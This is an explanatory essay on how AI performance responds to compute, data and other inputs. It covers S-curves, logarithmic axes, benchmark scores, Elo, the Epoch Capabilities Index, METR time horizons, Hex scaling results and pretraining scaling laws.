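# Linear, exponential and saturating returns in AI: how performance responds to compute, data and other inputs

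## Linear, exponential and saturating curves, and how an S-curve contains all three

AI systems generally perform better when developers train them on more data, give them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them), use more computing power for training, let the finished systems work longer on each task, or hire more researchers to improve the methods. The returns to each of these inputs are the performance gains from adding more of it. How quickly those gains shrink, and whether they ever stop, matters to a company deciding whether to pay for a system ten times larger and to anyone projecting future progress from past trends.

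People often describe returns in AI as linear, exponential or saturating, but a single S-shaped curve can include all three. It is almost exponential at the start, almost straight in the middle and flat at the end. The same data can also change shape when plotted on different axes, or against time instead of developers' spending.

An *input* is whatever someone increases to improve a system. A common input in AI is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the system. An *output measure* is a number that expresses performance, such as the percentage of test questions the system gets right. The *marginal return* is the extra output from one more unit of input, which is the slope of the curve at that point. Returns are *diminishing* when the marginal return falls as the input grows.

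### Five curves

In the formulas that follow, x is the input, y is the output, and the other letters are constants.

A linear curve has the form y = a + b·x. Every extra unit of input x adds b to the output y, whether it is the second unit or the thousandth.

An exponential curve has the form y = a·2^(x/d). Every extra d units of input double the output, so the marginal return is proportional to the current output. Exponential growth can be slow, as when a quantity doubles once a century, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast.

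A logarithmic curve has the form y = a + b·log₂(x), where log₂(x) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to x. Each doubling of the input adds the same amount, b, to the output. Solving for x gives x = 2^((y − a)/b), so under logarithmic returns the input must grow exponentially for the output to keep rising by equal steps.

In a power law, y = a·x^p, doubling the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor, 2^p. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* (Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen, 2013), a review of how cells amplify chemical signals, describes how the exponent p shapes the curve: an exponent of 1 gives a straight line, an exponent above 1 bends the curve upward, and an exponent between 0 and 1 bends it downward. When the output is an error that shrinks as the input grows, p is negative and each doubling removes a fixed percentage of the error.

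The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, y = L/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where e is about 2.718. L is the ceiling, m is the input at which the output reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness.

| Curve | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 8 | x = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5x | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Exponential, 2^x | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Logarithmic, 10 + 20·log₂(x) | 10 | 30 | 41.7 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
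| Power law, 10·x^0.5 | 10 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 20 | 28.3 | 40 |
| Power law, x^2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Logistic, L = 100, m = 8, k = 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 50 | 98.2 |

Each of the first four values in the logistic row is about 1.6 times the one before, so someone with only those four points would reasonably call the growth exponential. But if growth continued at 1.6 times per step, it would reach about 78 at x = 8, where the logistic curve is at 50, and more than 3,300 at x = 16, where the logistic curve is at 98.

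### The logistic curve, region by region

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the logistic curve in the 1830s as a model of population growth, and his reasoning explains its shape. The slope at any point is

k · y · (1 − y/L).

The factor y is the breeding population, and (1 − y/L) is the share of the available room that is still empty. Early on, there is plenty of room, so growth depends on the number of breeders. As the population nears L, growth comes to depend on how much room is left.

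The next table follows the curve in equal steps of input, each of size 1/k, on both sides of the midpoint.

| Steps from midpoint | Output, % of ceiling | Slope, % of its maximum | Output relative to previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 7 | – |
| −3 | 4.7 | 18 | × 2.64 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 42 | × 2.51 |
| −1 | 26.9 | 79 | × 2.26 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 100 | × 1.86 |
| +1 | 73.1 | 79 | × 1.46 |
| +2 | 88.1 | 42 | × 1.20 |
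| +3 | 95.3 | 18 | × 1.08 |
| +4 | 98.2 | 7 | × 1.03 |

Below about 10% of the ceiling, the room factor is between 0.9 and 1, so the percentage growth rate stays within 10% of its starting value. A true exponential would multiply by 2.72 at every step, and the logistic curve comes close to that. When the logistic reaches 10% of the ceiling, an exponential that matches its very beginning is at 11.1%, a difference that a little noise in the data would hide. At the logistic's midpoint, the exponential is at 100% of the ceiling, twice the true value.

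From 10% to about 27% of the ceiling, the slope is still rising but the percentage growth rate is falling noticeably, so neither an exponential nor a straight line fits well. The curve is nearly linear between about 27% and 73%, where its slope stays within about a fifth of its maximum. A line tangent to the curve at its midpoint is off by less than two percentage points at either end of this region. The region spans only two steps of input but accounts for almost half of the total rise. The midpoint is also the *inflection point*, where the slope stops growing and starts to shrink.

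Above 73% the curve saturates, in a mirror image of its start. The remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by a nearly constant fraction per step, from 26.9% to 11.9%, 4.7% and 1.8%. Each step takes as much input as a step in the middle of the curve but adds very little.

The *operating region* of a system is the part of the curve on which it currently lies. It depends on the ceiling, L, as well as the output. An output of 40 is in the near-linear region if the ceiling is 100 and in the almost exponential region if the ceiling is 1,000. A percentage score has a ceiling of at most 100, so an exponential fitted to it must eventually fail, as *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues about AI test scores. Many other measures have no obvious ceiling, so identifying the operating region requires an estimate of L.

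### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

A smooth curve that keeps rising toward a ceiling must eventually show diminishing returns, because its total gain is limited. But a curve can also show diminishing returns and never plateau. The logarithmic curve in the first table gains 20 points each time x doubles. That is 20 points per unit of input from x = 1 to x = 2, 2.5 points per unit from 8 to 16, and about 0.02 points per unit from 1,024 to 2,048. These returns diminish severely, yet the curve eventually passes every level, reaching 1,000 when x is about 800 trillion.

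If output has a ceiling, no amount of the same input will raise it past that level. Logarithmic growth has no such limit, but each equal gain in output requires multiplying the input by the same factor. In practice a buyer may run out of money in either case, but a fall in the input's price helps only if more of the input can still raise output.

Logarithmic and saturating curves are hard to tell apart over a limited range. The saturating curve y = 100/(1 + 4/x) gives 20, 33, 50, 67 and 80 at x = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the doublings add 13, 17, 17 and 13 points. With some scatter in the data, that would look like a logarithm that adds about 15 points per doubling. After six more doublings, the logarithm would reach 170 and the saturating curve would reach 99.6.

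A simple argument suggests that some fields have logarithmic returns. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take about 1 unit of resources to solve, ten that take about 10, ten that take about 100, and so on, and that people solve the easiest ones first. Ten solutions then take 10 units in total, twenty take 110, thirty take 1,110 and forty take 11,110, so each further ten solutions multiply the total by roughly ten. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt uses similar reasoning to propose a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many disparate problems. He claims it only as a first approximation over a reasonable range, and expects it to fail at both ends of a field's life, with returns that may be higher at the start and lower near the finish. Some evidence supports this. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to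 a field with its total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but something closer to a square root, which rises faster, in young ones. It is unclear how well a count of contributors measures progress.

### Logarithmic axes

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal additions, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Charts of AI progress often need a logarithmic axis because the inputs range over many powers of ten. The meaning of a straight line depends on which axes are logarithmic. If neither is, the line shows linear returns. If only the vertical axis is, it shows an exponential, and if only the horizontal axis is, it shows a logarithm. If both are, it shows a power law. The reader has to work out the power law's exponent from the numbers on the axes, because the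 steepness of the line on the page depends on how the chart was scaled.

Pharmacologists plot a drug's effect against its concentration, and the typical curve climbs steeply from zero and then levels off. Aronson (2019), in *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*, credits Alfred Joseph Clark (1885–1941) with first observing that this curve turns into an S when the concentration axis is logarithmic. Clark also noticed that the S is roughly straight between 20% and 80% of the maximum effect. The logarithmic axis creates the slow start of the S, which the original curve lacks. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *dose response relationships* (2025) recommends this axis because it stretches the low doses, where the response changes quickly, and compresses the high doses, where it hardly changes.

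The same band appears in AI. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses experiments in which a model attempts each problem up to thousands of times and keeps the best answer. The scores, plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, form a nearly straight line from about 20% to 80% and an S-curve over a wider range. Each further percentage point on the straight part requires multiplying the number of attempts, even though the line looks like steady progress.

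A formula makes the trap precise. Let C be the input and let the output, as a share of its ceiling, be

y = 1/(1 + (K/C)^B).

K is the input that gives half the ceiling, and B sets the steepness. Biochemists call this formula the Hill function. Since (K/C)^B equals e^(−B(ln C − ln K)), where ln is the natural logarithm, the formula is a logistic curve in ln C with its midpoint at ln K. The curve is therefore a symmetrical S for every positive B when C is plotted on a logarithmic axis, but it may or may not have an accelerating part when C is plotted on a linear one.

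Here are two cases, both with K = 100. The "per unit" columns give the average gain since the row above (or since zero, for the top row), in percentage points per extra unit of input.

| Input C | Output, B = 0.5 | Per unit | Output, B = 2 | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 24.0% | 1.7 | 1.0% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 0.29 | 50.0% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 76.0% | 0.029 | 99.0% | 0.054 |
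| 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.0017 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

On a logarithmic axis, both columns of outputs form an S that is steepest at C = 100. With B = 2, the curve is also an S on a linear axis, because the gain per unit rises about fiftyfold before it falls. With B = 0.5, the gain per unit falls from the first unit. A system at 9% on that second curve appears on the logarithmic chart to be near the start of a steep climb. The next tenfold increase in C will add more points than the last one did, but at less than a fifth of the previous rate per unit.

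The reason is that when C is much smaller than K, the formula is very nearly the power law (C/K)^B, which bends upward only if B exceeds 1. The curve accelerates against C only while y is below (B − 1)/(2B) of the ceiling, which is 25% for B = 2, 37.5% for B = 4, and approaches 50% as B grows. If B is 1 or less, the curve never accelerates. The borderline case, B = 1, is the one Clark redrew, and also the curve 100/(1 + 4/x) from above. *Input-output relations in biological systems* (Frank, 2013) plots B = 1, 2, 4 and 8 on both kinds of axis and shows how B can exceed 1. If two signal molecules must bind to the same target at once, the reaction rate is proportional to the square of their concentration, so B is 2. Real acceleration needs some mechanism by which units of input multiply one another's effect.

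B also determines the factor by which input must grow to take the curve from 10% to 90% of its maximum. Zhang and colleagues note that this factor is 81 for B = 1. For other values it is 81^(1/B), which is 9 for B = 2 and 6,561 for B = 0.5.

On such a chart, one system's curve can lie to the left of another's, rise more steeply or level off higher, and it matters which. In R. P. Stephenson's experiments on guinea-pig gut, which Aronson describes, three of the salts tested produced the same maximum contraction at different concentrations, so their curves lay side by side. Three others levelled off lower down, and higher doses did not raise them to the same maximum. Forethought applies the same distinction to AI, saying that moving a curve to the left usefully reduces the input needed for every score by a constant factor, but that a steeper curve or a higher plateau is the larger improvement.

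### Curves in an input and curves in time

Many charts of AI progress plot performance over time without showing inputs such as compute or data, so they mix the returns to those inputs with the growth of the inputs themselves. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that AI progress per year can be impressive while progress per unit of resources is poor.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, y = a + b·log₂(x), and the input doubles every d years from a starting value x₀, so that x = x₀·2^(t/d) after t years. Substituting gives

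y = a + b·log₂(x₀) + (b/d)·t.

The output grows linearly over time, by b/d every year, because the exponential growth of the input and the logarithmic returns cancel. If the input's doubling time goes from one year to four, yearly progress drops to a quarter, even though each doubling still adds the same amount.

Cotton-Barratt gives the same result as a corollary and credits the philosopher Nicholas Rescher with arguing it in the opposite direction in 1978. Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulate linearly while resources grow exponentially, and inferred that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with a hypothetical example from medicine. If spending on medical research grows 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in spending adds about 0.6 months. Spending would double in about 23 years, adding about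 14 months. If spending growth fell to 1% a year, the yearly gain would fall to about 0.2 months.

Other kinds of returns combine with input growth in other ways.

| Returns to the input | Output over time if the input doubles every d years | Output over time if the input grows from zero by a fixed amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Exponential, doubling every d years | Linear |
| Logarithmic | Linear | Logarithmic |
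| Power law, exponent p | Exponential, doubling every d/p years | Power law, exponent p |
| Hill function, steepness B | Logistic | Hill function, steepness B |

The power-law row may be the least intuitive. With an exponent of 0.5, returns to the input diminish throughout, and it takes four times the input to double the output. Output can still grow exponentially over time, because if the input doubles every year, the output doubles every two years for as long as the input keeps doubling.

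Suppose the input to the Hill curve with B = 0.5 grows tenfold every two years from C = 1. At two-year intervals, the output is then 9%, 24%, 50%, 76% and 91%. Progress speeds up from 15 points per interval to 26 and later slows to 15 again. The early acceleration over time comes entirely from the growth of the input, since each added unit raises the output by less than the one before it. If the input's growth slows in year 4 to tenfold every four years, the output reaches 76% in year 8 instead of year 6. On a chart of output against time, that slowdown looks like the approach of a lower ceiling, even though the ceiling has not changed.

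The curve's shape also depends on whether the input is a yearly amount or a running total. While spending grows exponentially, the two soon grow at the same rate, so the distinction doesn't matter. When spending levels off, a system that depends on the yearly amount stops improving, while one that depends on the running total keeps improving as the total rises, but more and more slowly.

Both power laws and exponentials have been fitted to the history of industrial costs. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that a product's cost falls as a power law of the total number produced so far. In the general form of Moore's law, technologies improve exponentially with time. The two laws coincide if production grows exponentially. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production records for 62 technologies,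 and Wright's gave the best forecasts. Cotton-Barratt derives Wright's pattern from logarithmic returns by assuming that learning effort scales with production and that breakthroughs multiply, so that two which would each halve the cost together quarter it. The number of halvings then rises logarithmically with effort while the cost falls as a power law, so the shape of the chart depends on whether its vertical axis shows halvings or cost.

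## Choosing a measure of AI performance

The same progress in AI can follow differently shaped curves depending on how performance is measured. Suppose a developer releases five models, and each after the first has four times the previous model's odds of answering a test question correctly. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

| Model | Score | Odds of a correct answer | Rating, 400·log₁₀(odds) |
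|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9% | 0.0625 | −482 |
| B | 20% | 0.25 | −241 |
| C | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| D | 80% | 4 | +241 |
| E | 94.1% | 16 | +482 |

The scores follow an S-curve, the odds grow exponentially and the ratings rise in a straight line. Each column determines the other two, so more test results of this kind could not settle which shape is the true one.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

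An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an *interval* scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts of the thing measured, but the zero point is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses temperature as an example. Going from 1°C to 2°C is as much warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 2 K is twice as hot as 1 K.

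An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress is linear, speeding up or slowing down requires an interval scale, because these claims compare the sizes of steps. Saying that capability doubles every year also requires a true zero. Adding 100 to each term of the series 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 101, 102, 104, 108, which still accelerates but no longer doubles.

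Test scores measure correct answers on a ratio scale, so a score of 20% means twice as many correct answers as 10%. But people want to know about the ability behind the answers. Lewis separates two steps, from the measurement to the thing it measures, and from there to the thing people care about. A loose relationship at each step is enough to preserve order, so the person with the higher maths mark is probably better at maths. Preserving the size of the difference requires both relationships to be extremely close, so marks of 6/10 and 4/10 don't show that one person is 50% better at maths.

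### Benchmark scores and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. On FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, one extra point means three more solved problems. How much extra ability that takes depends on which problems are in the set. According to *a benchmark is a sensor*, a thousand questions of similar difficulty will detect small improvements near that difficulty and almost nothing elsewhere. Spreading the questions across very different difficulties covers a wider range but leaves few at each level, so the results are noisier. A jump of 20 points on FrontierMath could come from a general improvement in mathematics or, as *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* points out, from a single new skill that 60 similar problems required.

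Scores near either end of the scale can also mislead. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A score of zero seldom means that a model has no ability at the task. All-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, can make gradual improvement look sudden.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published scores for the same models on FrontierMath and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition. Three of those models came out at intervals of roughly seven and six months:

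| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, high setting (January 2025) | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | 91% | 27% |

Across the same models, scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose in different patterns. The gains on the competition problems were 70 points and then 14, which looks like saturation, while those on FrontierMath were 10 and then 16, which looks like acceleration.

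Researchers can measure a language model's loss without test questions. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To compute the loss, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms over a large body of text and reverse the sign. A lower loss is better, and a fall of 0.1 means the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) has risen by about 10%.

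Loss has a true zero, which a model would reach by predicting every token with certainty, but real text is too unpredictable for that. The shape of a loss curve also depends on the units. Researchers often report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Losses of 3, 2.5 and 2 are equally spaced, but the corresponding perplexities of 20.1, 12.2 and 7.4 are not. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which scientists can measure exactly but which correlates only weakly with intelligence. Halving the loss does not by itself make a model twice as capable, just as reacting twice as fast does not make a person twice as clever.

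### Elo ratings

Chess organisations rate players with the Elo system, which turns the gap between two ratings into a forecast of the result:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Statisticians choose the ratings that best fit the results of past games, usually counting a draw as half a win. A player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, whether the two ratings are 300 and 200 or 3,000 and 2,900. A 400-point lead gives a player ten-to-one odds of winning. Each extra Elo point therefore multiplies the odds of winning against any opponent by about 1.006.

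Adding the same number to every Elo rating changes none of the forecasts, so the zero is arbitrary and a rating of 2,000 doesn't represent twice the skill of a rating of 1,000. Converting each rating R to 10^(R/400) gives a ratio scale, which is the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model from which Elo derives. In that model, the odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's, and a player with zero strength would lose to everyone. Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 Elo points, so a steady yearly gain in Elo and exponential growth in strength are equivalent descriptions of the same progress.

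Some AI leaderboards also use Elo ratings, with people comparing two models' answers and voting for the better one. An extra point means slightly higher odds that a voter prefers the model's answer. Elo measures strength on a single scale, so it fails for a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is useful only while models score somewhere between its floor and its ceiling, which often lasts just a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI uses it to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The core is one equation:

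score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that is large when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard. The function σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

Ho and colleagues started with only the scores, 1,324 of them from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing them. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on the same scale if other models were tested on both benchmarks. They chose a logistic curve for simplicity. They expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability except where a benchmark is much too easy or too hard, and the logistic curve has about that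 shape.

The equation does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to zero and its slope to one, which gives GPT-5 a capability of about 2.65. For its public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, which differs between benchmarks because their slopes differ.

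Epoch says that an ECI score is meaningless by itself and that the index has no maximum. It also describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but it warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with ECI. The three models in the table above have ECI scores of 130.0, 140.5 and 149.6. The gains between them, 10.5 and 9.1 points, are similar, even though the same models' results suggested saturation on one benchmark and acceleration on the other.

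A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses on different kinds of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The researchers first pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the length of each task. They then run an AI system six times on every task and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

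P(success) = σ(α·(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

Elo, the ECI and the time horizon all predict the odds of success from a difference between two numbers. The natural logarithm of the odds is:

| Measure | Log-odds of success | What the system faces | Source of the difficulty value |
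|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | (ln 10/400)·(R_A − R_B) | An opponent | The opponent's other games |
| ECI | α_b·(C_m − D_b) | A benchmark | Other models' scores on it |
| Time horizon | α·(ln h − ln t) | A task | Human working time |

An Elo rating or an ECI value corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, ln h, while Bradley–Terry strength corresponds to the horizon h itself. If ln h rises linearly, h grows exponentially, so a linear rise in ECI and an exponential rise in time horizon can be the same progress in different units.

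The data roughly support this. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons and obtained h = e^(3.69·C − 4.58), where h is the horizon in minutes and C is the capability estimate. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon doubles with each increase of 0.19 in C, which equals between four and five points on the public index. When Epoch launched the index, its rule of thumb was about five points per doubling.

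A two-hour horizon in METR's measure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people with little background on the task, like new hires or freelancers. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. A thousand separate one-hour problems also do not count as a thousand-hour task. The measure has no mathematical ceiling, but in May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

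### Lewis's case against every scale

Lewis argues that none of these measures is an interval scale of capability. Several are sound scales of something else, such as winning games or answering questions, but their relation to capability could be nonlinear in unknown ways. If so, a straight line on the chart is not evidence of steady progress in capability, nor is an upward curve evidence of acceleration.

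The spacing between models in the ECI comes largely from the assumption that benchmark scores rise with capability along a logistic curve. Take three models that score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark. On a logistic curve, the step from 88% to 98% is almost as large as the step from 50% to 88%. If scores rose in a straight line until they hit the ceiling, it would be about a quarter as large. Both shapes fit the data about equally well. Lewis points to a comparison in Ho and colleagues' paper in which a logistic curve explained about 86% of the variation and a straight line cut off at both ends explained about 87%. The choice matters less for the overall picture, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, but it can change the relative size of particular jumps.

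A deeper problem is that people write new benchmarks with current models in mind. If progress slows but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty, small improvements will produce large gains in score. The fitted slopes can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, shifted or stretched. Otherwise, the scores only rank the models. If all the slopes were equal, the ECI equation would reduce to Elo's, and every extra point would have the same effect on the odds everywhere. Even then, according to Lewis, the scale would measure a model's strength at answering mathematics questions, which need not be proportional to its strength at mathematics.

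The same METR test runs can yield an exponential trend in time horizon and a linear trend in percentage score, although time horizons look more solid because an hour is a natural unit. Lewis noticed that a model's percentage score on METR's tasks rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the full range from 0% to 100% covers about 17 doublings, a factor of roughly 130,000. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over doublings of length, so equal gains in score multiply the horizon by equal factors.

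Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than from AI. As a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes them rises much faster than the difficulty. A child who has not memorised the multiplication table needs a little longer than an adult to find an entry, but that adult might need weeks of study to answer a question that a mathematics doctoral student could answer quickly. Psychologists who model test-taking often assume that time rises exponentially with the gap between an item's difficulty and a person's ability, which would mean that difficulty rises only steadily as tasks get exponentially longer.

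Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes were an interval scale of capability, this gain of 426 minutes would exceed all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain is only about 1.3, or about 8 percentage points of score. Lewis concedes that this comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and horizons that long are very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the gain in minutes is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

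The oddity does not depend on one measurement, because any quantity that doubles every six months grows as much in the latest six months as in all its previous history. The same is true of a bank balance or a population that doubles at a steady rate, and nobody treats it as a paradox there. The example is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of capability, but it does not discredit minutes as a measure of task length.

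Lewis also sets out a reply to this, which is that time is what users care about. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a system that can do tasks twice as long might fairly count as twice as productive. If so, the exponential curve is the right one and test scores understate progress. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* similarly lists time horizons among the measures with natural units, and places Elo among "toy" measures, which are precise but further from practical concerns.

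The reply is strongest when the user's work resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear tests of success. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats. Economic value would be a more direct measure, but harder to connect to a particular model.

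The human completion times are also uncertain. METR's staff were about ten times faster than the outside professionals on tasks drawn from METR's own code. Timing a uniformly faster group of people would divide every horizon by the same number, which would lower the horizon curve on a logarithmic chart without bending it, but a bias that varied with task length would bend it. The fit can also respond counterintuitively to changes in the data. Editing the results so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. Lewis attributes this to the short tasks separating strong from weak models less sharply than the long ones do, so the slope of a single fitted curve falls between the slopes that would suit each group. Without the short failures, a steeper curve fits best, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

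Lewis does not claim that all scales are equally bad. Capability is surely closer to linear in ECI than in ECI raised to the 250th power, and people can often tell a big difference from a small one without a formula. Some comparisons need no interval scale. If one training method reaches a given score with a tenth of the compute another needs, it is ten times as efficient at that level of performance, whether the chart shows scores, odds or ratings. This comparison measures the input, which has natural units, and uses the output only to check that the two systems are equally good. It does not measure how much better a system would become with ten times the compute.

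### Hex, a game with a real ceiling

Games avoid much of this difficulty because being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it. However, Lewis observes that a chess program that never loses to a human is not infinitely better at chess, since part of its advantage is that it makes no clear mistakes. Still, an Elo rating in a game has a definite meaning, and some games have a known best possible performance.

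*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured performance at Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The training method was AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and calculated their Elo ratings from about 700 million games between them. The strongest snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so that Jones could set perfect play at an Elo of 0. Weaker play has a negative rating.

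For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached. On every board, ratings stayed at the level of random play until compute passed a threshold, then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and leveled off at zero, the rating for perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Because Elo can mislead when players cannot be ranked on a single scale, Jones also rated every snapshot by its games against one top player, and found noisier curves of the same shape.

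Combining that slope with the standard Elo formula shows how the curve would look on other measures.

| Compute, relative to the minimum for perfect play | Elo | Strength (perfect play = 100) | Games won against perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | −1,500 | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| 1/100 | −1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 1/10 | −500 | 5.6 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 50% |

Below the ceiling, Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, while Bradley–Terry strength rises slightly faster than in proportion to compute, with ten times the compute giving about 18 times the strength. The number of games won against perfect play would stay almost at zero for most of the increase in compute and then rise suddenly.

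Jones describes the slope more loosely, saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, which would make strength proportional to compute. A toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, also gives two-thirds. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, also found that Elo rises with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, and pointed out that this makes playing strength a power law in compute.

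The last two rows of the table differ only in compute. A change of measure can turn a linear rise into an exponential one, but it cannot turn unchanged play into improvement, so the ceiling at perfect play appears on all of these measures. The ceiling is hard to predict from the rise alone. Someone with data only up to an Elo of −500 could fit a straight line, but would need to know about perfect play to see where the line must end. In Hex, that knowledge comes from MoHex, and curves fitted to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones well.

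Individual training runs also levelled off, with each network's rating following a rough S-curve to its own plateau. The steady climb appeared only when Jones took the best result across networks of many sizes. A chart of one small network could therefore show a ceiling specific to that network, which a larger one would pass.

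## Fitting prediction error against compute, data and parameters

The first stage of building a large language model is *pretraining*, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token in a huge body of text. To measure the returns to pretraining, researchers train many small models, record each one's loss, and fit a formula called a *scaling law*. If parameters and data grow together, the reducible loss falls roughly as a power law in compute, and ten times the compute removes about a third of it. If only one of them grows, the loss levels off.

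### Learning curves before and after Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of the same datasets, and searched for the best model size for each subset. They describe a learning curve with three regions. In the first, the model has so little data that it can only guess. For example, image classifiers that saw fewer than about 25 pictures per category did no better than chance across 1,000 categories. In the second, the error falls as a power law of the amount of data. In the third, it flattens at an irreducible error caused by randomness in the data and mistakes such as wrong labels. They reached the third region only in toy problems.

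The slopes differed greatly between fields. In speech recognition the exponent was about 0.30, so ten times the data halved the error. In word-level language modelling it was about 0.066, so ten times the data cut the loss by only 14%. Changing the network's design moved the line up or down but hardly changed its slope.

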